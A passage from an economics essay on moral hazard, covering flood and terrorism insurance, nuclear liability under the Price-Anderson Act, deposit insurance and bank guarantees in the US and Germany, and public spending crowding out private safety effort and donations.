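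If cautious people are more likely to buy insurance, insured households could take more precautions than uninsured ones even if insurance makes people less careful. Suppose a cautious household takes four precautions without insurance but only three with it, and a careless household takes one and never insures. A survey would show three precautions in the insured home and one in the uninsured home, but would not show that the cautious household had dropped one.

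There is good evidence that cautious people are more likely to buy insurance. The Wharton Risk Center reports that people who strongly value being prepared for floods are more likely to insure, and that households buy flood insurance for peace of mind. In New York, people who valued preparedness were also more likely to combine insurance with flood-proofing, as were people who had previously suffered severe flood damage.

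But selection doesn't seem to explain everything. About 44 percent of the New Yorkers had insurance because their mortgage and location required it. They had not chosen to insure out of caution, yet they too had taken more long-term precautions than the uninsured. They also lived in riskier places, which gave them more reason to flood-proof, but the pattern remained after allowing for experts' estimates of each home's flood risk.

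Following the same households over time is a better way to separate selection from moral hazard. *Investigating moral hazard and property-level flood resilience measures through panel data from Germany* (Hudson and Berghäuser, 2023) did this with people whose homes or belongings were damaged in the German floods of 2013. It examined whether insured households added precautions more slowly, planned fewer, or were worse at carrying out their plans. Overall, it found no sign of moral hazard, and insured households continued to take more precautions. But only 227 of the 1,652 households in the first survey answered all three rounds, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. People who have recently been through a flood may also be unusually careful whether or not they are insured.

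The New York survey did find one sign of moral hazard. Among homeowners with similar incomes, flood risk and long-term precautions, those with insurance were less likely to have sandbags or flood shields ready, or to move their belongings upstairs as a flood approached. Insured homeowners make these decisions at the last moment, when damage is almost certain, their insurer will pay for much of it, and nobody from the insurer is there to check what they do.

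### Terrorism insurance

After the attacks of September 2001, private terrorism insurance was scarce. American insurers had covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies without charging separately for it, and the attacks cost them more than $30bn. Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, largely stopped covering terrorism. By early 2002, regulators in 45 states had allowed insurers to exclude it from commercial policies.

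The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to their commercial customers, who can usually decline it. After a large enough attack, each insurer pays losses up to a deductible, currently 20 percent of its previous year's premiums for the types of insurance the Act covers. The Treasury pays 80 percent of losses above that, until total insured losses reach $100bn. The government collects no premium in advance but can recover money afterwards through a surcharge on commercial policies.

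The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act probably increased private cover, at least at first. The insurance broker Marsh reported that the share of its clients with terrorism cover rose from 27 percent in 2003 to nearly 60 percent in 2005. Some of that rise would have happened anyway as insurers recovered from their losses and prices fell. In 2003, insurers' deductibles were 7 percent of premiums, and the Treasury paid 90 percent of losses above that. Congress has since reduced the public share. Insurers still sell terrorism policies under the stricter terms, so the original, more generous terms may not have been necessary for long. Free federal cover also makes it hard for private reinsurers to sell the same protection.

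An office owner can do little about the chance of a terrorist attack, which depends mostly on the attackers and the police. The moral hazard is more obvious for insurers. An insurer that covers many buildings on one city block could lose on all of them at once. Suppose its exposure on that block already exceeds its $200m deductible. If it insures another $100m building there and an attack destroys the block, the new policy adds only $20m to its own losses, because the Treasury pays the other $80m. A private reinsurer would charge more for such a concentrated portfolio, whereas the Treasury charges nothing in advance. But insurers still have to pay the whole deductible, so they have good reason not to build up that much exposure.

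### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s, American utilities were unwilling to build reactors without insurance against the damage an accident might do to others. Private insurers formed pools to share the risk, but could offer only $60m per site. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators of large reactors to buy that maximum, added $500m of federal indemnity, and capped total liability for an accident at $560m, the sum of the two. The government charged operators $30 a year for each megawatt of a reactor's heat output, so the operator of a safer reactor of the same size paid no less for the indemnity.

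Congress began replacing the federal indemnity with a mutual pool in 1975. If an accident cost more than the private policy would pay, every operator would have to contribute up to $5m per reactor. The government's share shrank as utilities built more reactors and insurers raised their limit. It reached zero for commercial plants in 1982, when 80 reactors at $5m each and $160m of private insurance made up the full $560m.

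Both layers are now much larger. Since 2024 operators have had to carry $500m of private insurance per site. If damages exceed that, each operator can owe up to about $166m per reactor, payable over several years, for an accident anywhere in the country. The two layers together provide about $16bn. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and the Act leaves Congress to decide how to compensate any remaining victims.

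The Act therefore led to private cover up to the limit and removed any reason to buy more. It is less clear how far the Act enlarged the insurance market. The $60m that insurers provided in 1957 would be worth over $600m in 2024 dollars, so the amount they cover has not grown in real terms. Most of the growth has come from the pool, which has required no federal money.

The pool does little to make an operator pay for its own carelessness. If a reactor accident causes $10bn of damage to others, private insurance pays the first $500m, and the operators of about 95 reactors split the other $9.5bn equally by reactor. The operator responsible pays $100m for its reactor, which is 1 percent of the damage and no more than any other operator pays per reactor.

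On the other hand, every operator loses money if any other has a serious accident, so each has a reason to want the others inspected. The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, to visit plants and grade their safety. The industry's mutual insurer considers those grades when it prices cover for damage to the plants themselves. The Act's shared liability may have encouraged this arrangement, but operators also feared tougher regulation and public opposition to nuclear power.

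Operators also have much to lose beyond their liability to others. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $1bn, far more than the plant's property insurance would pay, and the owner permanently lost the use of the reactor. Federal inspectors can also shut down a plant they judge unsafe. These pressures would remain even if the Act protected operators from every claim.

Estimates of the subsidy from the liability limit vary widely. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that it was worth about $22m per reactor per year under the rules then in force. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3m. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office put the figure at about $600,000, less than 1 percent of the cost of electricity from a new plant.

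The estimates vary so much because they depend on the chance of accidents worse than any that has happened in the United States. If a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing $100bn of damage, the $84bn above the limit amounts to an expected loss of $84,000 a year, compared with $8.4m if the chance is one in ten thousand.

The liability limit could be a large subsidy without having reduced care by much. A utility worth $10bn could not pay for most of the damage from a $100bn accident even if the limit were removed. Removing the limit and requiring insurance for the full amount would change its incentives more, if an insurer were willing to sell the policy and priced it according to the plant's safety.

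### Where care fell and where it did not

Risk-based premiums worked for fuel tanks partly because an insurer can easily check a tank's age and construction, which predict leaks well and which the owner can't disguise. Pricing the emergency measures that New Yorkers neglected would be much harder. A flood insurer could give a discount to people who own sandbags, but it would not know whether they would put them out in time.

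Unpriced cover doesn't always reduce care, because the insured party often still has a lot to lose. New Yorkers compensated for an earlier flood said the payment covered only about 45 percent of the damage on average, and they also had to live in the house afterwards. In experiments that Hudson and Berghäuser review, moral hazard appeared when deductibles were low but not when they were high, and was more likely when damage was more probable. Florida homeowners with high windstorm deductibles are also more likely to protect their homes against wind, although some may have chosen a high deductible because their homes were already protected.

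Who decides on the precaution also matters. A station owner can decide when to replace a tank purely on financial grounds. A family flood-proofing its home also considers its own safety and peace of mind. Inspectors who can close the plant oversee many of a nuclear operator's decisions, so liability is only one influence on how careful it is.

Disaster relief is harder to fix with any of these tools. An uninsured household has no premium that could be lowered if it took precautions, and no insurer to monitor it. The government can set conditions only before the disaster, by requiring people to buy insurance or by offering loans instead of grants. After the disaster, it will probably pay regardless of what precautions the household took.

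## Deposit insurance, bank guarantees and risk-taking

Unlike a promise of flood relief, a promise to repay depositors can prevent the disaster it covers. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig explained why in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983). A bank lets depositors withdraw their money at any time but lends it out for years. If the bank has to sell its loans in a hurry, it gets less than they are worth. So a healthy bank can fail simply because its depositors expect it to and rush to withdraw their money.

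Suppose a bank has 100 depositors with $1,000 each and has lent out all $100,000. The loans will repay $120,000 in two years, but the bank could sell them today for only $80,000. If 20 depositors need their money now, the bank sells a quarter of its loans to pay them. The remaining loans repay $90,000, or $1,125 for each of the 80 depositors who waited. If all 100 ask for their money now, the bank pays the first 80 and the last 20 get nothing. Depositors who expect more than 40 others to withdraw do better by withdrawing too, even if they know the loans are good and don't need the money yet.

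If the government guarantees every deposit, nobody has to withdraw for fear that other withdrawals will empty the bank. The run never starts, so the guarantee costs the government nothing. A bank could also stop runs by refusing to pay out after a fixed number of withdrawals. But if nobody knows in advance how many customers will need their money, the bank will refuse some who need it.

The loans in this example are good whatever happens, so the guarantee does no harm. But real banks choose their loans, and a guarantee can change their choices.

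### How insurance changes the choice of loans

For example, a bank might have $90 of insured deposits and $10 of its shareholders' own money, called equity or capital. It can make safe loans, which are equally likely to repay $105 or $95, or risky loans, which are equally likely to repay $130 or $60. For simplicity, depositors earn no interest and want only to get $90 back on average.

| | Safe loans | Risky loans |
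|---|---|---|
| Average repayment | $100 | $95 |
| Shareholders' average return with insured deposits | $10 | $20 |
| Insurer's average loss | 0 | $15 |
| Promise that uninsured depositors would demand | $90 | $120 |
| Shareholders' average return with uninsured deposits | $10 | $5 |

Shareholders keep what is left after the bank repays its depositors, and they can't lose more than the $10 they put in. The safe loans leave them $15 or $5, which is $10 on average. The risky loans leave them $40 or nothing, which is $20 on average. The risky loans are worth $5 less in total, but shareholders prefer them because the insurer pays depositors the missing $30 when the loans go bad. Of the insurer's $15 average loss, $10 goes to the shareholders and $5 is the value lost by making the worse loans.

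Uninsured depositors who saw the bank choosing risky loans would get only $60 half the time, so they would demand a promise of $120 for the other half. That would leave shareholders $10 in the good outcome and nothing in the bad one, or $5 on average. The bank would therefore make the safe loans. This is a simple case of market discipline, which works because the bank's funding cost depends on the risk it takes.

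Whether removing deposit insurance makes this bank safer also depends on whether depositors can see its loans. If they can't, removing it doesn't help, because depositors have to assume that a bank owing $90 would make the risky loans and keep the $20, so they demand $120 from every bank. A bank that owes $120 gets nothing from safe loans, which never repay more than $105, so it makes the risky ones.

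Robert Merton showed how to price such a guarantee in *An Analytic Derivation of the Cost of Deposit Insurance and Loan Guarantees* (1977). He treated it as a put option, a contract that gives its holder the right to sell something at a fixed price. In effect, the bank's owners can sell its loans to the insurer for the amount they owe depositors, however little the loans are worth. If the bank owes D and its loans turn out to be worth V, the insurer pays

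max(0, D − V)

With D at $90, the option is worth nothing if the bank makes the safe loans. If it makes the risky ones, the option pays $30 half the time, so it is worth $15. Because options are worth more when the outcome is more uncertain, a bank can make its guarantee more valuable by choosing loans whose results vary more. It can also do so by holding less capital.

A flat insurance fee would leave this choice unchanged, just as it did for owners of fuel tanks. Charging $15 to a bank with risky loans and nothing to a bank with safe ones would make the safe loans more attractive again, because the risky ones would leave shareholders only $5. Regulators can also require more capital. In the example, shareholders who have put in more than $30 of every $100 lent prefer the safe loans, because they would bear too much of the loss on risky ones.

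### Why a guarantee can also make a bank careful

A bank that lends for more than one round also has a charter value to protect, in the form of the future profits it would lose if it failed. Michael Keeley argued in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) that the fear of losing these profits discourages banks from taking risks.

Let the charter value in the example be C. The safe loans never cause the bank to fail, so its shareholders expect $10 + C. The risky loans cause it to fail half the time, so the shareholders expect $20 + C/2. They prefer the safe loans if C is more than $20.

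A guarantee can itself provide much of this value, because a guaranteed bank can borrow more cheaply. If the guarantee saves the bank $1.50 a year in interest, and shareholders discount future income at 6 percent a year, the saving is worth $25 to them. The guarantee then offers them an extra $10 for gambling, but also gives them $25 that they could lose by gambling. Which incentive is stronger depends on the bank, and theory alone can't settle it.

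### Deposit insurance in the early American states

Eight American states passed deposit insurance laws between 1907 and 1917, before Congress created the federal scheme in 1933. Calomiris and Jaremski (2019), in *Stealing Deposits*, use these laws to test whether insurance makes banks riskier. The states could insure only banks they had chartered, not federally chartered "national banks", so insured and uninsured banks often competed in the same town. Neighbouring states without insurance provided a further comparison.

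Member banks paid a small percentage of their deposits into a fund and could owe more in an emergency. The states did not guarantee the funds, so the protection was weaker than modern deposit insurance, but depositors seem to have trusted it. Calomiris and Jaremski's 2016 working paper estimates that insurance raised a bank's deposits by about 31 percent and its loans by about 25 percent, relative to comparison banks. National banks in the same states lost about 14 percent of their deposits.

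Insured banks also kept less in reserve. Their ratio of cash to assets fell by 3.5 percent and their ratio of capital to assets by 2.6 percent, while nearby national banks raised both. Small and young banks gained the most deposits from insurance, which makes sense because they had the least reputation to attract depositors.

Depositors' behavior is the clearest sign of weaker market discipline. Uninsured state banks that lent out more of their assets, held less capital or had foreclosed on more property tended to lose deposits over the next two years. At insured banks, depositors still responded somewhat to capital but hardly at all to lending or foreclosures.

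Deposit insurance did most of its harm during a boom in crop prices, which almost doubled between 1914 and 1919. Insured banks in the counties that benefited most from high prices expanded their lending the most. When the estimates control for local crop prices, the remaining effect of insurance on deposits falls by about two thirds and is no longer statistically significant. A guarantee may do little harm in years when banks have few attractive risks to take, in which case its early record would understate the harm it can do.

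Crop prices collapsed after 1920, and every state insurance system stopped paying during the following decade. Depositors lost money in all of them except Texas's. Other studies that Calomiris and Jaremski review found more failures among insured banks than among uninsured ones in Kansas and Texas.

Before 1908, deposits and loans grew no differently in the states that later adopted insurance than in other states. This makes it less likely that states adopted insurance because their banks were already heading for trouble, though small rural banks had lobbied for it and large city banks had opposed it. Nebraska and South Dakota both passed insurance laws in 1909, but the laws did not take effect until 1911 and 1916 respectively. Deposits moved to state banks only once the insurance was working, which suggests that the insurance caused the move.

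A smaller study by Aldunate (2015) of three pairs of states also found that insured banks gained deposits, but it found no increase in risk or failures. It compared only one year before insurance with one year after. Calomiris and Jaremski find that the effects on lending and capital grew over several years, so one year may have been too short for an increase in risk to appear.

In Kansas, where deposit insurance was voluntary, at least 35 percent of state-chartered banks stayed out. Insured banks there generally increased their risk less than insured banks in states where insurance was compulsory. When safe banks can leave, the remaining members have fewer careful banks to pay for their losses.

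### Germany ends its guarantees

The American study shows what happened when banks gained deposit insurance. Germany's public banks lost a guarantee, and researchers disagree about whether losing it made them safer.

Local governments own Germany's savings banks, which take deposits and lend to households and smaller firms in their own area. States and savings banks together own the Landesbanken, much larger banks that lend to big companies and raise money by selling bonds. Until 2001, government owners guaranteed all the debts of both and had to keep them supplied with capital. Private banks complained to the European Commission that this support was an illegal subsidy. On 17 July 2001, sooner than expected, Germany agreed to end it.

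The guarantee ended in stages. Governments still guaranteed debt from before the agreement, as well as new debt issued up to 18 July 2005 if it matured by the end of 2015.

The long transition matters because a bank loses charter value as soon as the government announces the change, while its creditors may not need to worry for years. Suppose the bank in the example has a charter value of $35, of which $25 comes from the guarantee. The announcement cuts the charter value to $10. While the bank can still borrow with a guarantee, safe loans are worth $20 to its shareholders, including the charter value, and risky loans are worth $25, so the bank switches to risky loans. Once it has to borrow from unprotected creditors who can see its loans, risky loans are worth only $10, and it goes back to safe ones.

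#### Riskier lending by the Landesbanken

Fischer, Hainz and colleagues (2014), in *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives*, find that the Landesbanken gambled. The working paper covers 1,578 loans to German companies between 1997 and 2008, almost all made by several banks together. At least one Landesbank led the group in about a quarter of cases. They measure a borrower's risk by its Z-score, a combination of accounting ratios that is higher for companies less likely to go bankrupt.

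Before the agreement, the Landesbanken's borrowers scored 0.10 below the average German company and other banks' borrowers scored 0.24 below it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Afterwards, the Landesbanken's borrowers dropped to 0.63 below average, while other banks' borrowers stayed at 0.24 below. The Landesbanken left their interest rates unchanged despite the extra risk, while other banks raised theirs by about half a percentage point.

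Borrower quality fell more at the Landesbanken whose credit ratings depended most on the guarantee. These banks had the most charter value to lose, and they also sold more guaranteed bonds while they still could. Sachsen LB, for instance, issued almost 16 times as much public debt during the four-year transition as in the two years before it, or about eight times as much per year.

Some of this money probably went into American mortgages. The Landesbanken backed investment vehicles that bought mortgage securities with very short-term borrowing. By the end of 2006 their exposure to these vehicles was €97bn, and Sachsen LB's share equalled 37 percent of its total assets. From 2007, governments had to bail out several Landesbanken. The mortgage investments are weaker evidence than the loans, because the Landesbanken were already backing such vehicles before they lost the guarantee. They backed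 6 percent of the world market for such borrowing in 2000 and 8.4 percent in 2006, so losing the guarantee may have increased their involvement.

The Landesbanken went on charging unusually low interest rates after new debt lost its guarantee in 2005, although the simple theory predicts that the gambling should have stopped then. They still had a large stock of money from guaranteed bonds to lend. They were also still big state-owned banks, so their creditors had good reason to expect a rescue, which later came.

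#### Two accounts of the savings banks

Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2014), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking*, compare 452 savings banks with 877 other German banks from 1996 to 2006 and find that the savings banks became more careful after the agreement. These banks stopped lending to their riskiest borrowers and relied less on debt whose price depends on a bank's risk. Investors also demanded higher yields on their bonds. The study finds none of these changes at the other banks.

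According to Houben's (2014) digest of the article, the savings banks also made smaller loans, charged higher margins and checked new customers more thoroughly. Gropp and colleagues' 2010 working paper reports that average loans shrank by 17 percent and interest rates rose by 0.46 percentage points, but their column for VoxEU, a website where economists summarise their research, gives 13 percent and 0.57 points. Both report that borrowers' average Z-scores rose by about 7 percent. The direction of these changes is therefore more certain than their size.

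Savings banks are useful for studying the loss of a guarantee because most are small. The average one had assets of €1.8bn, so creditors were unlikely to expect a bailout once the guarantee was gone. However, the borrower records come only from savings banks, so they show that those banks' customers improved after 2001 but not whether other banks' customers did too. For that comparison, the study uses the accounts of whole banks, which have less detail about individual loans.

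Germany's recession in 2002 and 2003 may also help explain why savings banks' borrowers became safer. The recession itself should have made the typical borrower riskier, but banks often tighten their lending in a recession, and cautious local lenders may have tightened more than their competitors even with a guarantee.

Körner and Schnabel (2013), in *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline*, reach the opposite conclusion about the same kind of bank. They find that savings banks' funding costs rose, which reduced their charter value and led them to take more risk. They attribute the increase to the Landesbanken, which share a network with the savings banks and passed on their own higher costs, rather than to closer monitoring by creditors.

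This account is supported by the fact that savings banks fund themselves mainly with deposits that deposit insurance already covers, as Germany's official council of economic experts pointed out in 2004. Most of their creditors therefore had no more reason to worry after 2001 than before. Gropp and colleagues report a rise in bond yields, which suggests that some investors did react, but bonds were a small part of savings banks' funding. The agreement also kept the guarantee on existing bonds, so it isn't obvious why their holders should have demanded higher yields.

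| Study | Banks it examines | Main comparison | Risk after 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer and colleagues | Landesbanken | Other lenders to German companies | Higher |
| Gropp and colleagues | Savings banks | German banks without the guarantee | Lower |
| Körner and Schnabel | Savings banks | Savings banks whose Landesbanken had smaller downgrades | Higher |

The results for the Landesbanken and those of Gropp and colleagues could both be true. The Landesbanken had more cheap funding to lose, and they could issue large amounts of guaranteed bonds before 2005. Savings banks were less sure of a bailout and had less access to the bond market.

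The two studies of savings banks are harder to reconcile. Gropp and colleagues report that savings banks linked to a riskier Landesbank cut their risk the most. By Körner and Schnabel's reasoning, these banks' costs should have risen most, leading them to take more risk. The studies may be measuring different kinds of risk, since a bank can turn away its worst customers and still become more likely to fail, for example if higher interest costs use up its profits. But Gropp and colleagues also find lower risk in the accounts of whole banks, so this can explain only part of the difference.

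All three studies depend on a single agreement that affected every public bank at the same time. Comparing banks that had more to lose with those that had less helps separate the guarantee's effect from other changes after 2001, but not completely. The studies also mostly cover banks adjusting to the loss of a guarantee they had long relied on. A bank that has never had a guarantee has no charter value to lose from its removal, and might behave better than either type of German bank did during the transition.

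Fischer and colleagues conclude that governments should not allow long transitions when they end guarantees. This seems right for banks like the Landesbanken, which could use the extra years to take risks with guaranteed funding. For a savings bank that mostly holds insured deposits, a shorter transition would do less to curb risk-taking, because most of its funding would remain protected after the guarantee ended.

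### Expected rescues and bank supervision

A government may rescue a bank without having promised to. If a bank is so large, or so important to other firms, that its failure would damage the whole economy, its creditors can expect the government to rescue it. People call such a bank too big to fail. Its creditors may then lend to it at low interest rates without checking what it does, as insured depositors would, even though no law protects them.

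*Bailouts And Moral Hazard*, a study of 781 banks in 90 countries, finds that banks were riskier when they seemed likely to get government support. They had less capital, and of lower quality, held more risky assets, and relied more on funding that could quickly disappear. This moral hazard fell after the American investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt without a rescue in 2008, but only for a short time, evidently because creditors were not convinced that governments would refuse again.

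A protected bank can also make its competitors riskier. Because it borrows cheaply, it can offer depositors higher interest and charge borrowers less. This lowers unprotected banks' profits and therefore their charter value, which gives them less reason to be careful. *The impact of state guarantees on banks’ risk-taking* (2006), from the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods, reports evidence that the competitors took more risk while the protected banks did not. The 90-country study also finds more risk-taking among competitors, but it finds more at the protected banks as well.

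If competitors react in this way, ending the guarantee for German savings banks may also have made the private banks that competed with them safer. The German studies that use private banks as an unaffected comparison group would then underestimate how much safer the savings banks became.

A government may introduce deposit insurance because its banks are already in trouble, so comparisons between countries can also make insurance look more dangerous than it is. Still, their findings about supervision fit the theory, because a capital requirement can restore a bank's interest in safe loans only if someone checks that the capital is real. Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache found in 2002 that countries with explicit deposit insurance were more likely to have banking crises, especially where legal and regulatory institutions were weak.

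Supervision also seems to matter when banks lose a guarantee. *Implicit guarantees and bank stability* examines a regulation that stopped parent banks from supporting their foreign subsidiaries. The subsidiaries became much more likely to default, and the increase was larger in countries with weaker supervision and less private monitoring. This doesn't prove that the subsidiaries took more risk, because losing a parent's support makes a subsidiary more likely to default even if its lending doesn't change. These guarantees were private, but the result suggests that a government should have capable supervisors in place before it withdraws a guarantee.

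### The American bank failures of 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) lent to and held deposits for technology start-ups. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term government-backed bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Federal insurance covers deposits up to $250,000, but about 94 percent of SVB's deposits were above that limit. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42bn, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

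On 12 March they also closed Signature Bank in New York and announced that they would protect all depositors at both banks, including those with deposits above the limit. Shareholders and some bondholders got no protection. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which runs the federal insurance fund, estimated that covering the uninsured deposits had cost about $16bn. It recovered the money through a special charge on other banks, mostly large ones. The charge depended on how much a bank held in uninsured deposits, not on how risky its assets were.

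SVB's failure casts doubt on how well market discipline works. Its large depositors had a lot to lose, and its published accounts disclosed its bond losses, yet most of these depositors stayed until the last days and then withdrew their money at once. They may have expected a rescue all along, or they may not have read the accounts, since a start-up chooses its bank mainly to pay its staff and get a loan. We can't tell which from SVB's failure alone.

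Either way, SVB could fund itself without paying much extra for the risk on its bonds. This gave its shareholders a reason to want the bank to hold more of them. If interest rates stayed low, the bank would keep the profit, and if they rose far enough to ruin it, others would bear much of the additional loss. Letting the shareholders lose everything does not remove this incentive. In the bank example, shareholders get nothing when the risky loans go bad, but with insured deposits they choose those loans anyway.

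There was also a good case for protecting the depositors. Other banks had bonds that had lost value and customers with deposits above the $250,000 insurance limit, and losses at SVB could have led those customers to run. SVB was a little like Diamond and Dybvig's healthy bank, because its bonds would have repaid in full if it could have held them to maturity. But it was not fully healthy, because it would have had to pay depositors higher interest for years while earning low interest on the bonds.

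It is hard to measure whether the protection has made banks less careful since March 2023. Banks with many uninsured deposits had the most to gain from any new belief that the government would protect all depositors. But their customers were also the most frightened, which may have made the banks more cautious. Comparing these banks before and after March 2023 would therefore mix the effect of the guarantee with the effects of the scare and of changes in interest rates and supervisors' attention.

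The rescue also did not raise the legal insurance limit for depositors at any other bank. It gave them a precedent for government help but no promise of it, much like households that have seen the government help uninsured flood victims. A bank with many such depositors may benefit from their confidence without having paid a premium or accepted any conditions in return.

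## When public spending replaces private spending

A government can reduce a firm's safety effort by doing some of the safety work itself, as the free tank inspectors did, even if it covers none of the firm's losses.

### Public money that does the same job

The plant in the earlier example shows how complete this substitution can be. An accident there would cost $200m. If the firm bears the whole loss, it spends $6.93m a year on safety, which is also the best amount for society. Now suppose the government spends g million dollars a year on safety at the plant, and that its work is exactly as useful as the firm's own. The chance of an accident becomes

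p = 0.10·e^(−(x+g)/5)

The firm now stops spending when x + g reaches $6.93m. So if the government spends $3m, the firm spends $3.93m. The chance of an accident stays at 2.5 percent, and taxpayers pay $3m that the firm used to pay.

Once the government spends $6.93m, the firm spends nothing. Public spending above that level makes the plant safer, because the firm has nothing left to cut, but it costs more than it saves. Raising public spending to $10m costs another $3.07m and reduces expected losses by only $2.3m.

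The result changes if the firm bears only part of the loss, whether because the public covers the rest or because the firm is too poor to pay it. This is what happens when the government spends $3m:

| Share of the loss the firm bears | Firm's spending before | Firm's spending after | Total spending after | Chance of accident before | Chance of accident after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | $6.93m | $3.93m | $6.93m | 2.5% | 2.5% |
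| Half | $3.47m | $0.47m | $3.47m | 5% | 5% |
| A quarter | 0 | 0 | $3.00m | 10% | 5.5% |

The firm that bears a quarter of the loss was spending nothing on safety, so every public dollar adds to safety, and the $3m reduces expected losses by about $9m. The firm that bears half the loss was also spending too little, but it cuts its own spending by the full $3m. To raise safety spending at that plant to $6.93m, the government would have to pay the entire amount.

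Even when safety stays the same, society may gain or lose money. If a public dollar bought twice as much safety as a private one, $3m of public money would replace $6m of spending by the firm that bears the whole loss, saving society $3m. If a public dollar bought only half as much, the $3m would replace $1.5m, and society would waste $1.5m.

If the firm cuts its spending to $3.93m and the government's $3m turns out to achieve nothing, the chance of an accident rises to 4.6 percent.

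### Public work that makes private work more useful

Public spending can have the opposite effect if it gives the firm something it needs before it can act. Suppose the plant has hidden faults, and the firm can repair only those that somebody has found. A public survey finds a share d of them. The chance of an accident is then

p = 0.10·(1 − d·(1 − e^(−x/5)))

where x is the firm's spending on repairs. If the survey finds nothing, repairs can't help and the chance stays at 10 percent. If it finds everything, this is the original example. When the firm bears the whole loss, its next dollar of repairs saves 4d·e^(−x/5) dollars, so it spends

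x = 5·ln(4d)

or zero where this would be negative.

If a survey finds 90 percent of the faults instead of half, the firm increases its spending on repairs from $3.47m to $6.40m, and the chance of an accident falls from 7.5 percent to 3.5 percent. Half of this improvement comes from the extra repairs, because the chance would have fallen only to 5.5 percent if the firm had still spent $3.47m.

A firm that bears only a quarter of the loss makes no repairs even if a better survey finds every fault, because the first dollar it spends on repairs saves it only a dollar. Public money spent directly on safety work therefore helps most at firms with little at stake. Using it to make a firm's own safety work more productive helps only if the firm has enough at stake to do that work.

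The same programme can reduce one kind of private effort and increase another. Suppose the firm that bears the whole loss pays $1m a year for its own survey, which finds half the faults. If a free public survey finds 90 percent, including all those the firm's survey finds, the firm will cancel its own and spend $2.94m more on repairs.

If a firm is already spending on safety, public work reduces that spending when it lowers the return on the next private dollar, and increases that spending when it raises the return. Both programmes make the plant safer at any given level of private spending, but $3m of substitute work reduces the safety gained from the firm's next dollar, while a better survey increases it. Public spending crowds out private spending when ∂²p/∂x∂g is positive and crowds it in when the derivative is negative.

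### When the taxpayers are also the contributors

In the plant example, taxpayers in general paid for the public work. Economists have also studied taxes on people who were already contributing voluntarily. Peter Warr showed in 1983 that such a tax may change nothing, a result economists call the neutrality theorem. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) extended it.

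Suppose two landowners voluntarily pay for a flood wall that protects them both. Each has $120,000 a year and values a 1 percent increase in the wall's budget as much as a 1 percent increase in the money they keep. Each therefore gives until the wall's total budget equals the money they have left. Both give $40,000, so the wall gets $80,000 and each owner keeps $80,000.

Now the government taxes each owner $20,000 and spends the money on the wall. If both kept giving $40,000, the wall would get $120,000 and each owner would have only $60,000 left. Both would rather give less, so each cuts their gift by $20,000. The wall then gets $80,000 and each owner has $80,000 left, the same as before the tax.

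Moving money from one owner to the other has no effect either. If the government takes $20,000 from the first owner and gives it to the second, the first spends $20,000 on the wall and the second spends $60,000. Total spending on the wall is still $80,000, and each owner still has $80,000 left.

This is a problem for the government because $80,000 is too little. Both owners would be better off if each paid $60,000 for a $120,000 wall, but neither will give that much voluntarily, since half the benefit goes to the neighbour. The government can get the bigger wall by taxing each owner $60,000, but then the gifts stop and the tax pays for the whole wall.

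The theorem assumes, among other things, that everyone whose money the government moves contributes both before and after the move. Suppose a third neighbour has only $40,000 and gives nothing. If the government taxes this neighbour $12,000 for the wall, the two richer owners cut their gifts by $4,000 each. The wall gets only $4,000 more, and the richer owners keep the other $8,000.

The theorem also requires contributors to know what the others and the government are paying. Barbieri and Malueg show that when people have private information, their contributions can fall by less than the public money, by the same amount or by more. According to *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good*, the theorem also fails if large contributors, such as countries, take into account how their contributions affect the prices of other goods.

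The most criticized assumption is that contributors care only about the size of the wall and their own spending money, not about who paid for the wall. James Andreoni argued in 1988 that this "pure altruism" could not explain simple facts about giving. It also has strange implications, such as that a contributor who loses $20,000 to a neighbour ends up no poorer. He proposed that people also get a "warm glow" from giving. Paying a tax doesn't give the same pleasure, so a donor who pays $100 more in tax for a cause will cut their gift by less than $100.

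Economists use "warm glow" for almost any motive for giving that doesn't depend on the total given. De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking point out in *Crowding-out or crowding-in* that people may also give out of habit, duty or guilt, or to improve their reputation. Few of these motives apply to a firm trying to avoid its own accidents, although it may want customers and regulators to give it credit for its safety work. The reasons the theorem fails for donors therefore give only limited grounds for expecting firms to keep up their spending.

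### What happens to donations

Most tests of crowding out concern charity. In the laboratory, researchers can hold everything else constant. In one early experiment, described in IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?*, researchers gave some participants $18 and their anonymous partners $2, then asked the participants how much they wanted to pass on. Other participants got $15 and their partners $5, as if the government had taxed the giver $3 and given it to the partner. If participants cared only about the final amounts, anyone willing to give $3 or more in the first case would give exactly $3 less in the second.

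*Government support and charitable donations* (de Wit and Bekkers, 2017) combines the results of earlier studies. In experiments of this general kind, people cut their gifts by an average of 64 cents for each extra dollar of government support, with a margin of error that puts the average between 58 and 70 cents. But in studies that use data from outside experiments, donations rise by an average of 6 cents. Across both types of study, about two thirds of the estimates show donations falling and one third show them rising.

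Laboratory experiments probably exaggerate how much donors respond to public funding. They usually involve few donors, and each participant knows exactly what the "government" has taken. Real donors know very little about the grants that charities receive, and they can't respond to grants they haven't heard about.

Data from real charities can hide crowding out. A hurricane leads both the government and private donors to give more, and a popular charity attracts money from both. In a 1998 study, Abigail Payne found no crowding out in a simple comparison of grants and donations. When she looked only at changes in grants that followed from changes in a state's overall spending on transfers to individuals, she found that a dollar of grants reduced donations by about 50 cents. Other data may exaggerate crowding out, because governments also respond to donors. American universities that raise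 more private money, for instance, tend to get less from the state.

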